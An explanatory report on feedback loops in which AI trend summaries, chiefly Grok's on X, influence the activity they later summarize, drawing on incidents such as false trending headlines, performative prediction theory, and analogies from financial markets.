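# Feedback loops when AI summarizes trends that its own summaries influence

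## What is the loop, and which products contain it?

A summary loop is a cycle in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) summarizes what is popular on a platform, people react to the summary, and their reactions become part of what the model summarizes next. In 2023, Amazon began putting model-written summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. In 2024, the social network X, formerly Twitter, began using Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to write headlines and summaries for trending stories.

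Descriptions could change what they describe long before language models existed. A rumor that a bank will fail can cause the failure, and a navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street soon makes the street busy. The effect of a prediction or description on its subject is called *performativity*. A trend summary is performative to the extent that people post, click or search because they read it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the whole cycle on a live platform. There are measurements of single steps, theory, evidence from neighboring fields such as finance, and some incidents that revealed part of the cycle.

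### One round of the cycle

Suppose a bridge closes in a large city and 2,000 people post about it within an hour. Software that counts phrases detects the bridge's name far more often than usual and flags it as a trend. A language model receives a batch of the posts and writes a headline and a short paragraph. The platform puts both on a page that many people open, including people who have never crossed the bridge. Some of them click, some search for the bridge, and some write their own posts, such as jokes, complaints about the mayor, or a memory of an earlier closure. In the next hour, the software counts 2,600 posts. The model receives a new batch to summarize, which includes the jokes and the complaints about the mayor.

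A topic's *activity* is what the platform measures, in this case 2,000 posts and then 2,600. Clicks and searches also count. *Prominence* is how visibly the platform displays the topic and its summary in one round, or one pass through the cycle. A headline at the top of the home page is much more prominent than a line at the bottom of a tab. The *stable signal* is the activity the topic would draw if the platform showed no summary.

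If interest in the bridge would have held at 2,000 posts an hour without the summary, then the summary caused 600 of the posts in the second hour. The counter cannot identify those 600, because posts are not labeled with their cause and nobody can observe the same hour without the summary.

The content of a trend can shift even when the count does not. If the model leads its second summary with the mayor, the people who arrive next will mostly have opinions about the mayor, and by evening the trend may be more about the mayor than the bridge.

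### Where the loop closes

Reactions can find their way back by three routes, and the routes work at very different speeds.

The fastest feedback loop runs through the text that the model reads, so it does not require the model to learn. The model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, stay the same, and only the posts it is given change. A model that has not been retrained for a year will still summarize the reactions to its last summary if those reactions are in the batch.

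The loop can also run through the ranking that decides what people see. X's *Trends Recommendations*, a help page with an engineering overview, describes software that splits posts into phrases, drops posts from accounts X considers not credible, counts the rest over several lengths of time and scores each phrase by how "trendy" the counts make it look. Machine-learning models then order the candidates for each user to maximize engagement. One of those models trains continuously on what users do with the trends they are shown. New posts can therefore raise a topic's exposure by adding to the count, and clicks can raise it by training the ranker. Complaints seem to affect fewer people. According to the engineering overview, reporting a trend hides it from the person who filed the report, although earlier on the same page X tells users that reports can influence trends across the platform.

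X personalizes many of its trends, so a topic's prominence varies from reader to reader, and one could think of many overlapping loops instead of the single loop in the bridge example. (In the European Union, the trends box beside the home timeline is not personalized.) Prominence also depends on more than activity. X assembles its Explore page, the section for trending material, from separate services for trends, events, videos and news, and a configuration file sets how many items each service contributes and in what order. If a slot is always at the top, whatever fills it is prominent even when there is little activity behind it.

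The slowest of the three routes is training, because it takes effect only when a new model is built. xAI uses posts from X to train Grok, according to Madhyamam Online's *X to use Grok AI to summarise news events within app*. Posts that repeat or dispute a Grok summary can therefore end up in the training data of a later Grok, whose weights would then carry traces of the earlier summaries. Stopping this would leave the other two routes open.

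### Grok's summaries on X

X put Grok's text on a relaunched Explore page on April 4, 2024. On May 3, it announced Stories, a feature with Grok's summaries at the top of the For You tab, which was then available only to Premium subscribers (*Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature*, 2024).

The important choice for the loop was to base Stories on what users wrote about the news rather than on the news articles. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* treats this choice as both the selling point and the danger. Musk said Grok sometimes went through "tens of thousands of X posts" for one summary. Reporters do not usually rewrite an article when a digest of it becomes popular, so a digest of newspaper articles stays tied to sources outside the platform. A digest of posts is tied to outside sources only as far as the posts are, for instance when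 users paste in passages from an article.

By February 2025 the summaries had a mixed record. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) judged that they captured public sentiment effectively, but it also listed false stories that X had promoted based on them. In one, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been ejected from government. In another, the basketball player Klay Thompson was accused of vandalizing houses in Sacramento with bricks, apparently because Grok took a joke literally (a "brick" in basketball is a badly missed shot).

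As of late 2026, X offers the summaries as a data feed as well as a page. Outside developers can request news stories with up to ten fields, including a headline, a summary, a "hook," a disclaimer, a cluster of posts and the time of the last update. X defines each of these objects as an AI-generated news story, according to API Evangelist, a site that catalogs software interfaces. The sample X gives developers is a market item, "Nebius Group Stock Plunges 30% Despite Q3 Revenue Surge and Meta Deal." The cluster of posts and the update time suggest that Grok still works as it did in 2024, summarizing posts and revising as more arrive. No field records how much of the activity came from people who had read an earlier version.

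X is also offering the same signal to marketers. *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Grok bots would search posts and brand mentions and offer marketers insights into trends. Marketers could feed the loop, since joining trends is part of their job.

X's help pages on trends and Explore don't mention Grok, so outsiders can only infer from what appears on the screen that the trend counter passes topics to Grok to summarize. It is also unclear from these pages whether Grok receives its previous summary when it updates a story. If it does, the text route is even shorter, because one summary can shape the next without any reader reacting.

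### Does one model do both jobs?

The model that ranks posts in X's main feed also carries Grok's name, but it is not the model that writes the summaries. X published the code of this feed, called For You, in January 2026 and updated it in May. In the accompanying notes, X (2026) describes a "Grok-based transformer," a transformer being the type of neural network behind most language models. It uses a person's history of likes, replies and other actions to estimate how likely they are to respond to a post with each of 15 actions, from a like or a repost to a block or a report. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for the hostile actions. The transformer code comes from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly, and was adapted for recommendation.

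That establishes that the ranker and the summarizer have a common ancestry in code, but not that they share weights, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The ranker outputs a set of probabilities rather than text. The miniature version that X released in May has two transformer layers, where a large language model has dozens, though the production ranker is presumably bigger. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a January 2026 comment from a German media research institute, also considers a specialized model likely and Grok's role in the feed unclear. Outsiders could not settle the matter from the January release because X had left out the training data, the trained model and the weights it gives to different actions (PPC Land, 2026).

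The loop does not need a shared model. If a summary in Explore prompts someone to like three posts about a bridge, those likes enter the person's history, which the feed ranker uses. The summaries can therefore affect the ranking through users' behavior, even if the two models are unrelated. The inputs X names in its notes include followed topics and a record of posts already served, but nothing that marks a like as the result of a Grok summary, though the list may be incomplete. A shared model would matter because the kinds of stories it tends to write up could also be the kinds it tends to rank highly, but there is no evidence either way on that.

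### The missile attack that did not happen

Human editors once worked on the trends feature that Grok took over. Before that, Twitter's algorithms listed surging keywords, often without explaining why they were surging. In 2020 the company set up a team of editors who wrote a line of context for trends and helped choose the posts beneath them, and a year later it brought in the news agencies AP and Reuters to support the work. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off the editors soon afterward. Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) gives this history as background to what happened on the new Explore page on its first day.

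On April 4, 2024, the false headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles" appeared among X's trending stories, both in Explore and in the home page sidebar. Iranian retaliation seemed plausible because Israel had hit Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week and killed two generals.

Mashable watched the page while the story was trending and saw a sudden rush of accounts with blue checkmarks, which come with a paid X subscription, posting the same copied text about an Iranian attack. X displayed many of these posts under the headline, along with an unverified video of explosions. In small print, X warned that Grok "is an early feature and can make mistakes."

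The posts, the summary and the display are on record, but the links between them are a deduction, as Mashable made clear. It said X's algorithms *appeared* to have taken the copied posts for a story, and Grok *must* then have written the headline from them. This is a sensible reading given what X says Grok summarizes, but Mashable had no log or statement from X to confirm it. If the filters against spam, bots and new accounts that X now describes were already running that day, the copied posts got past them.

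Mashable doesn't show whether the headline led more people to post about an Iranian attack, or whether such posts then changed the summary. It gives no count of posts from before or after the headline went up, and no later version of the summary to compare with the first. Anyone who cites the case as a rumor that fed on itself is assuming the last steps because they are plausible. The case is much better evidence of how little it took to start the cycle. A batch of identical posts from paying accounts was apparently enough to put an official-looking headline on the home page of X, where two years earlier an editor would have had to write it.

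### Jaguar's vanishing sales

On July 1, 2025, the top trending story in Explore had a headline that was wrong in a subtler way, "Jaguar's Sales Plunge After 'Woke' Rebranding." According to Grok's summary, European sales had fallen 97.5 percent year over year as of April 2025, and the plunge "coincides with" a controversial campaign that had replaced traditional car imagery with a more inclusive theme.

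Alex Lauer gave the missing explanation for Jaguar's fall in sales in InsideHook's *How AI Helped Amplify a Falsehood About Jaguar's "Woke" Rebrand*. Jaguar Land Rover, the parent company, had announced in 2021 that Jaguar would sell only electric luxury cars from 2025. To prepare, Jaguar stopped making most of its cars by the end of 2024, and later all of them. It was selling off limited stock in some places and had stopped selling altogether in others, so its sales would have fallen regardless of its advertising.

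Below the summary, X described the story as "a summary of posts on X" that "may evolve over time," and told readers to verify what Grok had written. A reader who looked up the sales figure would have found it correct. The error was in what the summary left out, and a disclaimer about mistakes doesn't help much with omissions.

The headline, the summary, the disclaimer and the posts that X featured below them are all documented. One of those posts, from the Fox Business host Charles V. Payne, suggested that the "creepy" rebranding was to blame and had more than 12.6 million views. That total combines the views the post collected on its own with those that came through Explore, so it does not measure amplification, though InsideHook's title treats the amplification as a fact. A summarizer of popular posts would also be likely to feature a post that already had millions of views. Measuring what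 the summary added would require the stable signal, which here means the views the post would have had without the summary, and a screenshot does not show that.

Grok probably took the causal story from posts like Payne's, since X calls the text a summary of posts. It is an assumption, though not a far-fetched one, that readers of the summary then wrote more posts about a woke Jaguar and that those posts shaped a later version. Lauer remarks that the true story, a planned halt in production, is poor material for social media engagement. If so, posts about the rebranding would outnumber posts about the factories in every batch that Grok received, and nothing in particular would have led later summaries to mention the halt.

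### Grok's replies, Digg and Amazon

X users can also tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true. Tens of thousands do so every day, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Grok has confidently spread misinformation during breaking news, for example about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, though Mantzarlis also cites research in which its assessments may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts. Unlike the Explore summaries, Grok's answers are themselves posts, so they appear on the platform where the summarizer finds its material without anyone having to read and repeat them first. In its account of how it detects trends, X does not say whether it excludes Grok's replies from the count.

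The replies may also be reducing what humans contribute. Users of X's Community Notes program write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. Thomas Renault and colleagues found that the number of proposed notes fell substantially after Grok's introduction, according to Indicator, which published Mantzarlis's piece. The researchers offer no evidence that Grok caused the fall, but speculate that people may use it as a substitute. X admitted automated writers to the program in September 2025. They wrote an average of 11 percent of the notes rated "helpful" in December and about 18 percent in early January. If both trends continue, models will write more of the corrections in circulation.

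The loop at Digg, a news aggregator, runs through two websites. The version that went online in May 2026 covers AI news, which it finds by following 1,000 researchers, investors and media people chosen from X's social graph, the map of who is connected to whom. OpenAI's Sam Altman heads the list in Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. These people are also likely to read a site about AI news. Whenever one of them posts on X about something they found on Digg, Digg picks up a signal that it helped create. A few dozen such posts would carry far more weight in a panel of 1,000 than among tens of thousands of posts. Nobody has shown whether this happens to any noticeable degree. A fixed panel has an obvious appeal for Digg, which had shut down an open beta only months earlier because bots had flooded it and its chief executive no longer trusted the votes and comments.

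The loop runs far more slowly in Amazon's review highlights. Amazon introduced them in 2023 to a subset of US shoppers on mobile devices, who saw a short paragraph about the features and opinions that came up often in a product's written reviews. The feature, labeled "Customers say," now runs in six countries, and shoppers can tap on a theme such as picture quality to see how many reviews praise or criticize it. Amazon uses only reviews from verified purchases and requires several customers to share an opinion before a highlight can include it. Someone reacting to the paragraph therefore has to buy the product and write a review before their opinion can count, which prevents the instant pile-ons that X allows.

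The paragraph's place on the page also does not seem to depend on how much activity a product draws, beyond the minimum number of reviews. But its choice of subjects could feed back into later summaries through new reviews. A shopper who has read that customers complain about the remote control will probably pay attention to the remote control, and may well mention it in a review. The rule about shared opinions keeps one eccentric reviewer's opinion out of the summary, but not an opinion that many customers share because they read the same paragraph before buying.

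## When does the loop settle, run away or lock in?

In the bridge example, the first summary raised the count from 2,000 posts an hour to 2,600. The higher count makes the next summary more prominent, which draws more posts, and the cycle repeats. The count could level off a little below 2,900, or it could climb until people on the platform talk about little else. The outcome depends mainly on the *feedback gain*, the extra activity that one more unit of prominence causes.

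Economists have long debated a similar problem. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), illustrates Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. Some forecast will therefore come true as long as the outcome stays within limits and responds to the forecast without jumps. But the argument does not show whether a forecaster who publishes, watches the outcome and publishes again will ever arrive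 at that forecast.

### Stable models and optimal models

Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, addresses that question. It began with *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021). Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. The paper replaces that source with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each model the data that would result from deploying it. In *repeated retraining*, a developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the model with the lowest average error on those data, and repeats the process with the new model.

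A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it brings about gives the same model back. It is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it brings about. The two can differ, as one of the paper's examples shows. In it, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. A forecast of 83 percent is wrong because the coin lands heads only 77 percent of the time. Yet the wrong forecast has the lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable.

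Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of predicting well *steering*, as opposed to learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because at a stable point the data never contradict the model, even if a better model exists. A developer can check for stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking for optimality is much harder, because it requires knowing how people would have reacted to every other model. A platform that simply keeps updating its trends may therefore reach a stable point, but has no reason to expect an optimal one.

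### The condition for settling

Retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to the model. The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 makes this precise with three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they bring about differ by at most εd. (The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance one has to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.)
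- The *strong convexity* γ describes the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The loss has to be shaped like a bowl, and γ is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere.
- The *smoothness* L limits how quickly the slope of the bowl changes when the data or the model change.

If ε is below γ/L, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

The proof takes two models a distance d apart and bounds the distance between them after one round of retraining. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their loss functions differ by at most Lεd. If the loss functions have curvature of at least γ, a change in slope of that size moves the lowest point by at most Lεd/γ. The retrained models are therefore at most εL/γ times as far apart as the originals. Ten rounds shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was if that factor is 0.5, but can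 leave up to 35 percent of it if the factor is 0.9.

No larger limit on ε would work for every case. Perdomo and colleagues show this with an outcome that always equals 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's prediction. With squared error, γ and L are equal, so the limit on ε is 1, and retraining sets the next prediction to the outcome just observed. If the first prediction is 0 and ε is 0.5, the next predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2. If ε is 1, the prediction rises by 1 every round and there is no stable point. If ε is 2, the predictions are 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing. There is a stable point at −1 in this last case, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

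The bowl shape of the loss matters too, because if the loss is a straight slope, retraining can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the reaction. Adjusting the model in small steps by gradient descent, instead of refitting it completely, doesn't help either. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) found in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that the limit γ/L is just as sharp for gradient descent.

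These are worst cases, so a loop above the limit may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations on real credit records, assuming that loan applicants would adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled when the assumed adjustments were small and swung back and forth when they were large.

### A loop simple enough to compute by hand

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a version of the loop that needs only arithmetic. In its example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The time people spend watching then has two parts, one that reflects the video's quality and one proportional to the prediction.

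The same arithmetic works for trends. Let *s* be a topic's stable signal, *h* its prominence and *g* the feedback gain. Activity in a round is

*y* = *s* + *g* × *h*

and the platform then sets the next round's prominence to

*h* = *y* / (1 + δ)

where δ is the *damping*, a deliberate shrinking of prominence relative to activity. With δ = 0, the platform displays topics exactly in proportion to their measured activity. In Hardt's paper, a model carries out the second step by retraining, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. On a trends page a simple counter could do it.

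At a stable point, *h* stays the same from one round to the next. Putting the first equation into the second gives *h* = (*s* + *gh*)/(1 + δ), and therefore

*h* = *s* / (1 + δ − *g*).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by *g*/(1 + δ), so the loop settles if *g* lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Without damping, the limit on the size of *g* is 1, as in the theorem. Perdomo and colleagues used this same loop with *s* = 1 to show that this limit is tight.

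In the bridge example, a prominence of 2,000 caused 600 extra posts, which makes *g* 0.3. If interest held steady and nothing else changed, the third hour would bring 2,780 posts and the hourly count would settle at 2,857.

Nobody appears to have published a value of *g* for a live summary feature, so the gains in the table below are only illustrative. In each column, *s* is 10, there is no damping, and the platform shows no summary in round 0.

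| Round | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1.1 | *g* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 21 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 77.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 185.3 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 89.1 | 640.0 | 6.7 |
| Settles at | 20 | 100 | never | 6.7 |

With a gain of 0.5, activity doubles and comes within 5 percent of its final value in four rounds. With a gain of 0.9, it grows tenfold and takes 28 rounds to come that close. With a gain of 1.1, it runs away, and the formula for the stable point gives −100, which cannot be a number of posts.

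The first two rounds look much the same for gains of 0.9 and 1.1, so someone watching the early counts could easily mistake one for the other. Small errors in *g* also have large effects near the limit. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final activity, from 100 to 200. The *self-caused share*, the fraction of activity that exists only because of earlier summaries, equals *g* once an undamped loop has settled, so at a gain of 0.9, nine posts in ten would not exist without the summaries.

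A negative gain means that prominence reduces activity. For example, a summary might answer a question that people would otherwise have searched for or posted about. The count then alternately falls and rises. At a gain of −0.5, it drops from 10 to 5, rises to 7.5, drops to 6.25, and settles near 6.7. At a gain of −1, it alternates between 10 and 0 forever. Stronger negative gains produce the same alternation because a count cannot fall below zero.

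Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a milder case from traffic. If an app predicts a slow trip, some drivers stay away, which makes the trip faster. Suppose rain would add ten minutes if nobody reacted to forecasts, and each extra minute in the forecast takes half a minute off the trip. The stable forecast then adds six minutes and 40 seconds for rain. That forecast is correct, but it understates the delay rain would cause if nobody reacted to forecasts.

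### A settled loop can rank topics wrongly

A loop can settle and still be inaccurate. Suppose topic A has a stable signal of 10 and a gain of 0.2, while topic B has a stable signal of 6 and a gain of 0.6. Without summaries, A would draw far more activity. With summaries and no damping, A settles at 10/0.8 = 12.5 and B at 6/0.4 = 15, so B ranks first.

The ranking starts out right, with A leading B by 10 to 6 before any summaries appear. The lead shrinks to 12 to 9.6 after one round and 12.4 to 11.8 after two. In the third round B overtakes A, 13.1 to 12.5, and stays ahead. More data would not correct the wrong ranking, because each topic's prominence now matches its measured activity exactly. The counter also cannot show that summaries cause 60 percent of B's activity and only 20 percent of A's.

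Hardt's equations allow for this. If the gain differs from item to item, each item's stable signal is multiplied by a different factor, so the order at the stable point can differ from the order of the stable signals. Nobody has measured the gain of either story in the Jaguar case, but a summary probably prompts more new posts about the rebranding than about the halt in production. That would favor the rebranding story even if the two had started out equally interesting.

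### A label that keeps itself on

So far, we have assumed that prominence rises smoothly with activity. Many platforms also use labels that are either on or off, and these can produce two stable points for the same topic.

Suppose a topic gets a "trending" label when it reaches 100 posts an hour, and the label increases its activity by 60 percent. If the topic steadily draws 70 posts an hour without the label, it stays below the threshold and remains unlabeled. Once labeled, the same topic draws 112 posts an hour, which is enough to keep the label.

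A brief push therefore decides the outcome. If 30 extra posts arrive in one hour, perhaps from automated accounts, the count reaches 100 and the label appears. The next hour brings 112 posts with no further help, and the topic keeps trending long after the 30 accounts stop posting. The burst of copied posts behind Grok's false headline about an Iranian missile attack is the kind of push that could do this, though there is no evidence that the headline sustained itself.

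A topic with a stable signal of at least 62.5 but below 100 can settle in either of two states, with the label or without it. Below 62.5, it cannot stay at the threshold even with the label's help, and at 100 or above it reaches the threshold without a push. A topic that has gained the label therefore keeps it as interest falls from 100 to 62.5, while an identical topic without the label would never gain it in that range. Someone comparing the two would see a popular topic and an unpopular one, although they differ only in what happened to them earlier.

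The theorem on retraining does not rule this out, because the threshold violates its conditions. A single post can change activity from 70 to 112, so no finite ε limits the reaction. Smoother versions can have the same problem if the response is steep enough. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) reports a related effect in an opinion model where a platform sends everyone the same constant recommendation. Once the recommendation passes a certain strength, the model undergoes a fold bifurcation, in which a pair of resting states appears or disappears.

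A label that reduces activity would cause flickering instead. Suppose the stable signal is 120 and the label cuts activity by 40 percent because people read the summary and move on. The label appears at 120, activity drops to 72, the label disappears, activity returns to 120, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues use an equivalent example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, to show that a stable model may not exist. Thresholds like these occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

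### What happens when attention runs out

Runaway growth eventually stops because people have limited time to post. Suppose a topic can draw at most 1,000 posts per round. With a stable signal of 10 and a gain of 1.1, activity reaches this ceiling in round 25 and stays there, because without the limit the loop would produce 1,110 posts in the next round. The loop is then stable at a high level of activity, about 99 percent of which is self-caused.

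The plateau can outlast the interest that started it, and while it lasts, the topic looks like any other very popular one. If the stable signal falls from 10 to zero, the summaries alone would still produce 1,100 posts per round, more than enough to fill the available attention. In reality, people tire of a topic, which lowers the gain. With no independent interest left, the plateau collapses once the gain falls below 1.

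If there are no jumps, a ceiling ensures that a stable point exists, by Simon's drawing argument or its equivalent for many topics. Finding one can be hard when thousands of topics affect each other. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that just above the limit γ/L, computing even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This holds even for squared error and linear reactions. Any method that learns only by retraining and looking at the result may need exponentially many rounds. These results concern the hardest cases, and the stable point for a single topic can be found with one division.

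When topics compete, a small accident can also make one of them dominant for a long time. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) models users who divide their attention among several channels. A user's attention to a channel depends on what the people around them engaged with, the channel's current share of all engagement, and its quality. Chance then determines whether the user engages.

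If quality has no weight, one channel eventually gains a monopoly. In a network where influence can travel from anyone to anyone, any channel that starts with at least one supporter has some chance of gaining it. If quality has some weight and every channel has some quality, no monopoly is permanent and the starting point eventually stops mattering, though this can take a very long time. When the weight is small, one channel stays close to a monopoly for long periods before another replaces it, and halving the weight roughly doubles a monopoly's expected length. In simulations with 500 users and five channels, popularity followed quality at a weight of 0.8, but worse channels sometimes became very popular at a weight of 0.1.

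Ravazzi and colleagues compared their model with weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube from June 2020 to July 2023. Each channel's share of views varied from week to week, but for most channels the running average settled. This is consistent with the model in the case where quality matters, but it is weak evidence for the model's feedback effect, because the averages would also settle if each channel merely had a loyal audience of constant size.

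### Two guarantees for strong feedback

The 2020 theorem covers only weak reactions. Two results from 2026 go beyond that case, and both could be misread as showing that summary loops need no intervention.

If the platform rescales prominence after every round to keep the total constant, much as a trends page has a fixed amount of room, feedback cannot make every topic grow. Only the proportions between topics can change. Hardt proved that these converge to the proportions of the stable signals, however strong the feedback. Feedback with the same gain for every topic repeats the existing proportions, while the stable signals move them a little toward the true ones each round, so the starting proportions gradually fade.

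How fast the loop settles depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the signal. The prominence of all topics can be drawn as an arrow whose direction represents their proportions. If a click is 90 percent the platform's ranking and 10 percent quality, as in Hardt's illustration, the tangent of half the angle between this arrow and the stable signal shrinks by at least a tenth per round. An arrow that starts at a right angle to the stable signal is within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

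The result requires a stable signal above zero, a nonnegative gain, and a starting arrow that does not point in exactly the opposite direction. The demanding assumption is that the gain is the same for all topics. Hardt relaxes it somewhat, but the feedback still must not tilt the stable signal, and the feedback on topics A and B does tilt it. If their gains are 3 and 9, and their stable signals form an arrow of length 1 that is still in the ratio of 10 to 6, the rescaled loop settles with B about 7.5 times as prominent as A. Rescaling prevents the runaway but makes the ranking error much worse.

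Hardt's equations also describe averages over a large population, so they leave out the chance events that produce long monopolies in the model of Ravazzi and colleagues. Averages are probably a reasonable approximation for a page that counts millions of posts, but they are a worse one for Digg's panel of 1,000 people.

Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about how people react. Their result applies to *no-regret* algorithms, which are learning methods whose average error over many rounds becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Many standard methods qualify under suitable conditions, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a developer runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is close to stable, and gets closer with more rounds. This holds even when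 people's reactions change abruptly at a threshold. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest round brings the predictions ever closer to one half.

Farina and Perdomo's result requires a bounded loss, an algorithm that does not use randomness, and a developer willing to randomize over old models. A bounded loss already rules out activity that grows without limit. They write that common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, meaning that developers do not have to keep replacing their models as those models change the data. Activity can still be high. A model can also be stable in this sense when a trend is locked in. For example, a model that predicts 112 posts for the topic with the trending label is stable if 112 posts arrive.

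### Where a summarizer departs from the theory

Most of this theory is about models that are retrained, but a summarizer may keep the same weights for months. The loop still runs, and the equations for *y* and *h* still apply, because they need only a display rule and people who react to it. The guarantees about learning algorithms do not apply, because a summarizer with fixed weights does not minimize any error from round to round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language models that influence their own training data, but those models are also updated.

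A model's text can deteriorate badly when its weights keep updating on its own output. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models kept learning from text while they were running. When a model learned from its own output and then wrote more, the output became almost entirely repetitive, with a repetition score of 0.99, compared with 0.02 when learning was switched off. About 98 percent of the damage disappeared when the model learned from generated text that its own updates could not influence. The experiment suggests that a summarizer with fixed weights is fairly safe from this kind of decay, though the models were small, with 125 million and 760 million parameters. No people took part, so the experiment does not show what readers do with the summaries.

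Hardt has a more direct result for the slow route through training. If every new training set contains a fixed share of fresh, independent data, the influence of the first model fades geometrically. With 10 percent fresh data, a tenth of the remaining gap closes in each round. If developers keep all old data and add equal amounts of fresh and generated text each time, the gap still closes, but cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. A post that a person wrote after reading a Grok summary is not fresh in this sense, because it is not independent of Grok. A training set of only human posts could therefore contain less of a stable signal than it appears to.

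The theory also assumes numerical quantities, but a summarizer writes text. The theorem requires a distance between models and a limit on how much the data change per unit of that distance. There is no obvious distance between two headlines, and adding a single word such as "woke" could change the reaction completely. The gain therefore depends partly on the wording and can change every time the model rewrites the summary.

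A summary of one topic can also increase activity on another. If a summary about the bridge mentions the mayor, it will probably raise the number of posts about the mayor too. Suppose each topic has a gain of 0.5 on its own and also adds 0.6 posts to the other topic per unit of prominence. Each would settle if the other had no effect on it, but together they behave like a loop with a gain of 1.1 and run away. Hardt's equations cover such cases if someone knows all the cross-effects, but a platform that checked its topics one at a time would miss the problem.

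The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so a given model always gets the same reaction, whatever was deployed before it. But readers who have seen four summaries of the bridge closure are unlikely to respond to the fifth as they did to the first. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to reactions that depend on the whole history. The simple loop has no term for that history, so its gain would have to fall as the story aged.

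News constantly changes the stable signal, *s*. Hardt shows that if the feedback stays safely below the limit, the effect of the loop's starting point still fades as *s* changes, but the loop may never settle. The loop follows interest with a delay that grows with the gain. Suppose a topic has settled at 100 posts per round with a gain of 0.9 when all independent interest suddenly ends. The next round still brings 90 posts, and the seventh brings 48. With a gain of 0.5, the count would have halved in a single round. A changing *s* also makes the gain harder to estimate, because a rise in activity could come from the news or from the summary.

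The number of rounds in a story's life can matter as much as the point at which the loop would settle. If the platform updates its summaries once an hour, a loop with a gain of 0.9 needs more than a day to come close to its stable point, and many stories are over by then. A gain of 1.1 would do little harm if the story fades after three updates. But if the platform updates every few minutes and people react just as strongly to each update, a gain of 1.1 can carry a minor topic to the top of the page within a few hours.

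## What do financial markets show about signals that contain the observer's influence?

Nobody has published a feedback gain for a trend summary, but researchers have spent more than a decade estimating a closely related number for financial markets. Traders act on prices, and their trades move the prices they see next. Central banks have a similar problem when they use market prices to learn about the economy, because their own announcements move those prices. Exchanges also keep very detailed records, often timing each event to the millisecond, so if records alone can ever separate the effect of news from the effect of earlier activity, they should be able to in financial markets.

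### Reflexivity according to Soros

The investor George Soros set out his theory of *reflexivity* in the 1987 book *The Alchemy of Finance*. In his account, people in a market try to understand their situation (the cognitive function), and their decisions also change it (the participating function). When both functions operate at once, people's views and the situation depend on each other, so neither is a fixed starting point for working out the other. Soros concluded that such a market need not tend toward equilibrium. Prices and the business conditions they supposedly reflect can reinforce each other, sometimes producing a boom that then reverses.

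One of his examples is the conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year and has a million shares, which trade at $20 each. It buys a second company, which also earns $1 million but costs only $10 million, and pays with 500,000 new shares. Earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33, although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth bid up the shares. The company can then make its next purchase with fewer new shares, so for a while the investors' belief that it is growing raises its earnings per share.

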